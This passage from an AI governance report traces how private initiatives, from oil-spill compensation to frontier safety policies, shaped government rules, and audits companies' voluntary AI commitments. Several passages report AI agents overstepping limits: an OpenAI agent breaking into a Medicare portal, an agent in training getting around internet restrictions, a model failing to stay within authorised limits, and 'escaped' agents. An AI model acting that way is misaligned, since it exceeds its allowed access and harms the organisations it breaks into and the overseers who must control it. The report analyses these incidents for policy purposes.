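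Countries would not need identical laws to join an alert system. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC. They found that these forums often pursue the same goals by different means. For example, one region controls bias through voluntary safeguards and another through representative data. The study compares stated policies, so it doesn't show whether any of the forums would act quickly. Still, it suggests that members of an alert system could agree to provide the same result, such as an answer within an hour, and each decide whether it comes from a cybersecurity team, a regulator or a regional centre.

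The most practical combination would therefore be a wide alert network built on existing cybersecurity teams, a separate line between Washington and Beijing, and emergency powers that stay with national governments. A small task force could maintain the standards. None of this requires a new agency or a treaty, though it would work far better if American law required companies to report incidents. Other governments could begin without such a law, since Singapore didn't need Washington's permission to suspend computers on its own territory, nor did Kenya to search its own port's records.

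## Private initiatives that entered government texts

Companies and experts can warn each other, test models and write safety rules without waiting for a treaty. Supporters of such private initiatives argue that governments often adopt the results, which would save time. Most government texts on AI resemble something that a company published earlier, but it is harder to show what governments borrowed and whether they would have written the same thing anyway.

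### Four levels of precedent

A private initiative can be a precedent at four levels, and it doesn't have to pass through them in order.

| Level | What governments take | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The subject | Officials cited the initiative or invited the people behind it |
| Wording | Phrases or clauses | The texts share unusual details, or the same people helped to draft both |
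| Practice | A way of working | Governments or other outsiders use it or rely on it |
| Law | A duty | A treaty or statute in force requires the practice or something close to it |

At every level, the initiative must also come before the government's action, but coming first is weak evidence of influence on its own. The same disaster may prompt companies and governments to act separately, and the companies may finish first because fewer people have to agree.

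Matching words can mislead too, and one unusual detail can be better evidence of company influence than a page of common principles. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that influence and coincidence seem equally likely at the start. If a promise to test AI models appears in 90% of the texts that companies influenced and 80% of the others, finding it raises the probability of influence only from 50% to 53%. If an unusual clause appears in 40% of influenced texts and 2% of the others, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

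In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that an international norm rarely spreads on its own until about a third of states have adopted it, and that some states matter more because the norm fails without them. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China.

### Compensation for oil spills

The supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, and its crude oil polluted the coasts of England, the Channel Islands and France. Seven oil companies that operated much of the world's tanker fleet responded with the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP. An owner whose ship spilled oil would clean it up or repay governments' reasonable clean-up costs. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by the federation that ran the scheme, dates the agreement to 7 January 1969. The agreement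 took effect that October, when the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined, and covered 80% within another six months.

Governments adopted a treaty on the same subject, the Civil Liability Convention, on 29 November 1969. It entered into force on 19 June 1975, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. The companies had agreed on their text less than 11 months before governments did, but their scheme was working more than five and a half years before the treaty, mostly because it did not need ratifications.

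ITOPF claims that the treaties were based on TOVALOP and a later scheme in which cargo owners paid a second layer of compensation. But ITOPF is an interested party, and Abecassis, in *IMO and Liability for Oil Pollution from Ships*, traces the efforts of both governments and companies to the *Torrey Canyon* spill. According to Rafgård (1986), in *Intertanko*, the shipping industry set up TOVALOP as a stopgap because it expected the treaties to take time, so the industry is unlikely to have given governments the idea of writing them.

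The two texts also differed on the main legal point, the owner's liability. TOVALOP made owners liable unless they could prove they were not at fault, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard (1975). The treaty imposed strict liability, so owners had to pay even if they were blameless, with a few exceptions. If a tanker leaked because of a hidden defect that no careful owner could have found, the owner might have escaped payment under TOVALOP but not under the treaty. ITOPF's history describes the original TOVALOP scheme as strict liability too, but the minister's account seems more reliable because he was describing rules then in operation.

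Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* describes how the tanker owners later copied the governments, revising their scheme in 1978 to mirror the convention. Their insurers were initially reluctant, because countries that had not joined the treaty would get its benefits without its burdens. The worry applies to any generous private scheme, since a government that already receives compensation has less reason to ratify. In this case, such compensation did not stop ratification. *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from the federation, counted 32 countries that had ratified.

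TOVALOP is a precedent for governments using a private scheme in practice. Some ports required ships to carry its certificates, and many coastal countries relied on it until they joined the treaties. The shipowners let it expire in 1997, a year after stronger versions of the treaties entered into force.

### Cyberattacks and terrorist videos

Microsoft published proposals in 2015 and 2016 for how states and companies should behave in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* records that in February 2017 it called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", in which governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on private companies or critical infrastructure. Governments also influenced Microsoft. According to War on the Rocks, some officials asked why the company's first paper covered only the conduct of states, and other critics asked why Microsoft was acting alone.

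The Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018 partly addressed both complaints. The Accord's *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal protection* describes the companies' promises, which include protecting all customers and not helping governments attack innocent citizens.

Seven months later, President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) counted 370 signatories to the call, including 51 governments. A critic in The Cipher Brief's *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide* complained that technology companies were running the process and framing the debate, including the words used in it.

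There is some evidence of shared drafting, but it comes from an advertisement. DGA Group's *Developing and securing multilateral agreement on global cyber norms* describes the consultancy drafting norms for an unnamed technology company, in a programme that "culminated" in the Paris Call. DGA Group has a reason to exaggerate its role, and no independent account confirms it.

Other accounts point to governments' own earlier work. MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* says the principles are loosely based on UN efforts. Digital Watch's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* names a UN expert group and the Budapest Convention among the sources. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* credits UN norms and a global commission of experts. The fund produced that brief with Microsoft, so it had little reason to understate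 the company's role. The evidence supports the view that Microsoft influenced the agenda. It may also have influenced the wording, but this is unproven.

By February 2021, 79 states had joined, about 41% of the UN's members. This was above the one-third mark, but Russia and China had not joined, and the United States did so only that November. The German Marshall Fund noted that nobody monitored whether signatories kept to the principles. France still used the format of a single text for governments and companies again for the AI declaration of November 2026.

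Governments took something more concrete from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in June 2017. Its members shared digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so each company could recognise a file that another had removed. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook.

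New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call with other governments and companies on 15 May, 61 days after the attack. The Call names the companies' forum and suggests investing in it and expanding it. This endorsement of an existing practice by name is much better evidence that a private initiative entered a government text than a similarity in principles would be.

They also got the forum to change its practice. It adopted a protocol for attacks that someone films and spreads online, and first used it after a shooting in Halle, Germany, on 9 October 2019, less than seven months after Christchurch. The forum later became an independent organisation.

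The next legal step was an EU regulation that has, since June 2022, required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an official order. The European Commission had proposed it in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack, so it did not originate with the Call.

### From company promises to state law

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight promises at the White House. The promises were only partly a private initiative, because officials had negotiated them with the companies. The G7's Hiroshima code followed 101 days later. Each promise has a counterpart among the code's 11 actions. The code adds risk-management policies, technical standards, and protections for personal data and intellectual property.

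Many of the shared subjects, such as testing, would probably appear in any AI code. But both texts also ask for "insider threat safeguards", and both include using AI to address the greatest challenges facing society or the world, which is unusual in a list of safety measures. The US government also helped to write both, and the White House said at the time that it wanted the promises to support the Hiroshima Process. This is good evidence that the promises influenced the wording of the G7 text, but the agenda was the G7's own, since its leaders had launched the process in May.

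Companies were further ahead of governments on safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter precautions for more capable models. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger security and safeguards. The research group that became METR had helped develop the idea. Five weeks later, the British government published a list of safety practices for frontier developers, and the first was "responsible capability scaling".

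OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies before the Seoul summit of May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies promised Britain and South Korea that they would publish such a policy, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The signatories included developers that had not designed the practice, among them companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

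The EU's code of practice of July 2025 calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and matching precautions. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

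So a company practice became a legal duty in a little over 27 months. Coincidence is unlikely, because requiring companies to write their own safety rules and fining them for breaking those rules is a distinctive approach. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, notes that in October 2024 Anthropic also called for government action within 18 months and presented its policy as a prototype for narrowly targeted regulation. California's law took effect 14 months after that call.

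The company that writes the first version of a rule can also limit how strict the law becomes. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it, although he gave his own reasons. SB 53 dropped both requirements. It also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The law can therefore enforce a company's framework more easily than it can stop the company from weakening it.

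Ebner and colleagues cite a writer named Alais, who puts this objection more sharply, warning that protections which depend on a technology executive's goodwill could disappear tomorrow. SB 53 partly answers the objection, because companies must now have some rules and follow them. Whether companies kept their earlier voluntary promises is a separate question.

### What experts' unofficial talks contribute

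Ebner and colleagues, working with the Geneva Graduate Institute, use "informal diplomacy" to mean flexible channels of cooperation that include people outside government and aim to build trust. They reviewed published work and surveyed and interviewed experts. These experts thought cooperation was most feasible in the near term on training and resources for governments, incident reporting, and a shared vocabulary of risks. None of these requires a country to reveal sensitive technical details.

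The experts ranked companies lowest of all the groups they rated, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency and accountability. They trusted academics and civil society more but thought these groups had little power to shape results. Companies still have to be included because they know the most about the models. Ebner and colleagues suggest inviting the engineers who build the models instead of companies' policy staff. This is sensible for incident reporting, since an engineer is more likely to know what a log does and doesn't record.

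These findings describe what experts think is feasible and whom they trust, but they don't show that informal talks have changed any government text. The report presents such talks as a bridge to binding regulation, not a substitute for it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI, including one that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, ministers in Seoul listed severe risks, including AI systems replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission".

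The Beijing talks could plausibly have influenced the wording of the Seoul ministers' statement, though this is less certain than for the Hiroshima code. The shared phrase is unusual, and Bengio was also leading the scientific report that governments had commissioned for the summits. But researchers who test models had been discussing autonomous replication since at least 2023, so the scientists in Beijing and the officials in Seoul may have drawn on the same work. Chinese scientists had accepted the red line in Beijing, but their government did not sign the Seoul statement.

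Unofficial talks are probably most useful for preparing terms that officials can adopt when they decide to negotiate. Ebner and colleagues recommend using these talks to work out a non-binding system of incident reports and a shared classification of risks. Scientists from two countries who agree on a definition still can't make either government send a warning.

### Project Glasswing and the June directive

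On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that day that the model was general-purpose, but that Anthropic considered its hacking abilities so strong that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

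Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were mostly American technology companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and could now find them faster than they could fix them. The company then announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. It expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and hoped the project would push institutions towards "operating norms" for such models.

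OpenAI had already restricted a release in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. Glasswing added an organised programme to repair software during the delay. This was a fast response to a dangerous capability that had not yet caused harm, since partners started work before most governments could have agreed to meet.

Foreign governments had no common procedure for getting access to the model. They had to approach Anthropic, which had consulted the US government on expanding the project. Almost three months after the April announcement, the European Commission was still looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with the company about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In the meantime, the Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An Emirati official told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so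 that countries could apply similar standards and avoid having controls imposed on them.

On 12 June the US government showed how little those partners could rely on. At 5.21 p.m. it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass something in the models, presumably their safeguards.

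CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available, so the order did not directly cut Glasswing's partners off from Mythos Preview. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later.

Access returned on unequal terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which includes the company's earlier notices, records that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after government approval. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, and Axios described the result as an ad hoc licensing regime. By November, Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to organisations it had vetted.

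Glasswing might be called a precedent for diplomacy because a company identified a shared danger, supplied defenders in many countries and consulted its government. There is fair evidence that it influenced governments' agendas, although the claim that it started wide discussion with governments comes from Anthropic. The case that it influenced their practice is weaker. Anthropic chose partners by what they maintained and how secure they were, whereas Washington chose by nationality, so a Canadian engineer at an American power company could have qualified under Anthropic's rule but not under Washington's.

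The June order is better evidence that a state can override a private arrangement within hours. The US government acted without a treaty, a vote or a public explanation, and far faster than governments acted together at any point that year. This supports the view that governments are slow by choice, at least where they have authority over the company concerned. But the US had that authority because Anthropic is American, and it could not have imposed the same order on a developer in Hangzhou.

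Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider checking their users' nationality. If companies do this, the next order could be harder on other countries. Anthropic had to disable the models for American customers too, which gave Washington a reason to lift the controls quickly. If a company could block only foreign users, the government would face much less pressure at home to lift them.

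### The call to slow down and the White House accord

By September the private initiatives concerned the speed of AI development. AI company employees had raised the subject in a letter, and Jacob Coxon had raised it in a public warning, before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate globally.

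Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

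The essay's effect on the agenda is unusually well documented. The call for control of frontier models came nine days after the essay, and Norway's prime minister attributed the call to concerns voiced inside AI companies. Two days after the call, Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. The summer's break-ins had also alarmed governments, so the essay was not the only cause.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

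The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay was published, and two of the accord's signatories had just promised to admit outside evaluators. But its inclusion of an external auditor does not prove that the drafters borrowed from the essay, because outside scrutiny was already a common idea. The EU's code of practice had asked for independent evaluation of some models a year before the accord, and California's vetoed bill had included auditors a year before that.

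An auditor usually checks at intervals whether a company followed its own procedures, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and might notice an escaped agent in the week it escapes. During the weeks when OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in but not reported it, an evaluator with access to the record could have asked whether anyone had warned the Australians. A yearly audit might not have found the delay until the following spring.

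Even an embedded evaluator would have improved the response only if the company's contract allowed them to contact a government. Otherwise, the evaluator could only have asked questions inside the company and waited. A pledge to admit evaluators should therefore state whom they may warn and after how long.

The accord also left out the pace of development, Amodei's main subject. Zuckerberg's company signed it two weeks after he questioned the need for a slowdown, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's essay helped set the agenda, but there is no good evidence yet that any government has taken wording, practice or law from it.

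Coordinating the pace of AI development may depend on governments more than the other proposals do. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a pact to delay more capable models could be seen as such an agreement. Each company can admit evaluators immediately, but companies may need a government's permission to slow down together. They would also need Chinese developers to slow down, or a reason to believe their lead was large enough to slow down without them.

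### How much time private initiatives save

The table gives the time between each initiative and the government step most often linked to it, and the highest level that the evidence supports.

| Initiative | Government step | Months between | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOVALOP, January 1969 | Civil Liability Convention adopted, November 1969 | 11 | Practice |
| Companies' counter-terrorism forum, June 2017 | Christchurch Call, May 2019 | 23 | Practice |
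| Cybersecurity Tech Accord, April 2018 | Paris Call, November 2018 | 7 | Agenda |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | 3 | Wording |
| Company safety policies, September 2023 | California law in force, January 2026 | 27 | Law |
| Scientists' red lines, March 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 2 | Agenda, possibly wording |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | US directive, June 2026 | 2 | Agenda |
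| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Less than 1 | Agenda |

The shortest gaps between a private text and a government text are a poor sign of influence. Governments can borrow a subject or a phrase within weeks, but they need much longer to turn a practice into a legal requirement. The one case that reached law took about as long as the Council of Europe needed to write its AI convention, and it went through a state legislature, where no foreign government could block it. A private text may save drafters some work, but legislators or foreign governments still have to agree.

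Like the earlier list of institutions that followed crises, this table leaves out most failures. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no government imposed a pause. Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention has not become a treaty either.

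In an emergency, having a practice already running matters more than having a government copy it into law. TOVALOP was paying for clean-ups years before the treaty could, and the counter-terrorism forum already had members and a shared database when governments needed them. Both schemes served their members' interests, since tanker owners wanted predictable liability and platforms did not want to host murder videos. An AI company has a similar interest in learning from a rival that the rival's agent has escaped, but less interest in telling a regulator about its own.

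The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments could do what they did after Christchurch and ask, in their next joint text, that the companies also send their warnings to national contact points. This would not cover developers outside the forum, including the Chinese ones, and members could still decide what to report. But the companies would not have to build a new channel, and governments would only have to agree on who receives the warnings.

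## Audits of voluntary commitments

Asking companies to warn governments helps only if they do so even when the news is embarrassing. Researchers have checked how well AI companies kept earlier promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

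The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some companies may have scored low here because they have legitimate reasons to keep their security measures secret. Secrecy would not explain the low average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a company gains nothing by hiding a reward it wants people to claim.

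Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, which matters most in an emergency. They got it for signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The point did not depend on how quickly they would report an incident. OpenAI later took at least 29 days to tell Australia about an incident it had already recorded.

The 53% average could be too low, because the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. It could also be too high, partly because companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound. Without those indicators, the average would fall to about 47%.

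Wang and colleagues also did not compare these companies with any that had promised nothing. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would probably have done so anyway to sell them. The score therefore measures how much of the promised behaviour companies could show, but not how much the promises changed what they did.

### The Seoul promises

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies later joined the 16 that had made the Seoul commitments. The companies' safety frameworks were due before the French summit in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20 companies (60%) as having published one, which was the easiest commitment to check. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and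 the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, so some counts put the number of missing frameworks at eight.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises in the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

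The benchmark was deliberately demanding and the industry is young, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing clause on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Inexperience can't explain why companies leave out what their competitors have already promised.

Some of the gaps would matter in an emergency. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and many relied on terms that can't be measured, such as "severe".

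Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company could score well by writing promises it then ignored. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. Grok 4 also exceeded hacking thresholds in a draft of the framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August.

### What the scorecards can see

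The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on what the index calls existential safety, which covers preventing catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers.

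The survey adds information that companies don't otherwise publish, but companies can choose which questions to answer. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. Sixteen days after that cutoff, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The reviewers could not have foreseen the break-in, and OpenAI itself didn't notice it for weeks, but the incident shows how little published policies and test results can reveal about what happens inside a company.

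Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20% because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, covered a wider range of practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A government deciding whether to rely on a company would learn more from individual items, such as whether the company has promised to report an escaped agent, than from the total score.

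Signing a commitment does not reliably indicate good practice either. Mistral signed in Seoul and finished last in the index, behind DeepSeek, which had not signed. In November Mistral also signed the Paris Declaration.

### Responsible Care

A much older study of the chemical industry did compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't. After the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation, the main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all members to adopt it. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much members had to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

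In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used emissions reports that US law required factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's weighted emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

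Members polluted more than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990, non-members began improving faster and members did not.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

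King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A polluting company could join, look much like a clean one to outsiders, and face less pressure to change. Their explanation fits the data, but they studied only one programme, so they could not compare it with a version that punished members for breaking the rules.

The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, since each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments are also harder for outsiders to check. King and Lenox could audit a voluntary programme only because the law required members and non-members to report the same facts. Nobody has an equivalent record of what happens inside AI companies, but a law requiring incident reports would start to create one.

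### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Audits can also miss cases where a company changes a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally implied that the company would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But its new policy turned some stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would adopt them if its competitors did or if it had a clear lead.

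Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it found that governments moved slowly and that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness. It also thought that it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without help.

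*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes two further arguments for the change. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports require review by outside experts only in certain circumstances.

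In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also argue that if the problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

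On balance, though, they think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They point out that the pledge always had an escape clause, which the company broadened in the policy's second version to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. But the company had let many people believe that the pledge was binding.

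They are right that changing a pledge openly is better than quietly breaking it. But this still leaves governments with little to rely on, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. An audit could find that Anthropic had fully followed its policy before and after the change. California's SB 53 would allow the same kind of change.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score, 34%, to a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four more revisions.

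Anthropic backed away from a pledge, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

Governments could have the same difficulty with thresholds as Anthropic, because the emergency triggers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose may be just as ambiguous. Officials may find it easier to agree that an agent has escaped than that a model can help make a weapon.

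### The training pauses of 2026

Within months of these changes, two of the four companies paused some of their work anyway.

| Company | When it became public | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Higher-risk training environments, and outside tests of hacking skills | Several weeks for the training |
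| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that the September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

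These pauses suggest that a company will sometimes slow down while its competitors continue. OpenAI announced its September pause within five days of the incident, faster than governments could have negotiated one. But the pauses were short, so we can't infer from them whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals caught up.

The pauses are also weak evidence that pledges work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their pledges by the time they paused. The original idea was to stop before a dangerous model could do harm, but the pauses came after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. A government that wanted to rely on a pause in an emergency would need a way to check that it was happening.

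### Who chooses the rules

Even if companies kept every promise, people could object that the companies had no right to set the terms. The 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are based in six countries: the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates. People elsewhere could suffer from a failure without any say in how much risk a company accepts.

Companies also choose which dangers their rules cover. Cohere's framework leaves out the risk that AI systems might act autonomously or copy themselves, because the company considers the research immature. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February revision removed references to cyber operations without explaining why. Six weeks later, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and used Project Glasswing to choose who could access it. No written rule required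 this caution, so a foreign government could not have known from the policy that Anthropic would act this way.

The best defense of voluntary commitments is that companies can test a rule before governments make it compulsory. Anthropic says that rules for AI risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and its trouble with thresholds supports this. If a treaty had fixed those thresholds in 2023, governments might now be negotiating over how to replace them. Legislators can also compare 12 frameworks and take the best clause from each, which they could not do if every company had waited for a law.

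But testing helps only if someone outside the company can see the results, and companies can also use revisions to weaken rules. The people at risk would also still have no say during the trial. Before copying a company's rule into law, governments could partly make up for this by asking countries without frontier developers to comment. That would delay the law but not the company's practice, which would already be in place.

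The objection matters more for limits on risk than for emergency warnings, which few countries would refuse no matter who drafted the procedure. How much risk of disaster to accept is a political question, and companies have no special claim to answer it.

### What makes companies keep their promises

The best evidence for outside checks and penalties comes from comparing Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to improve safety. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two programs came from the threat of punishment.

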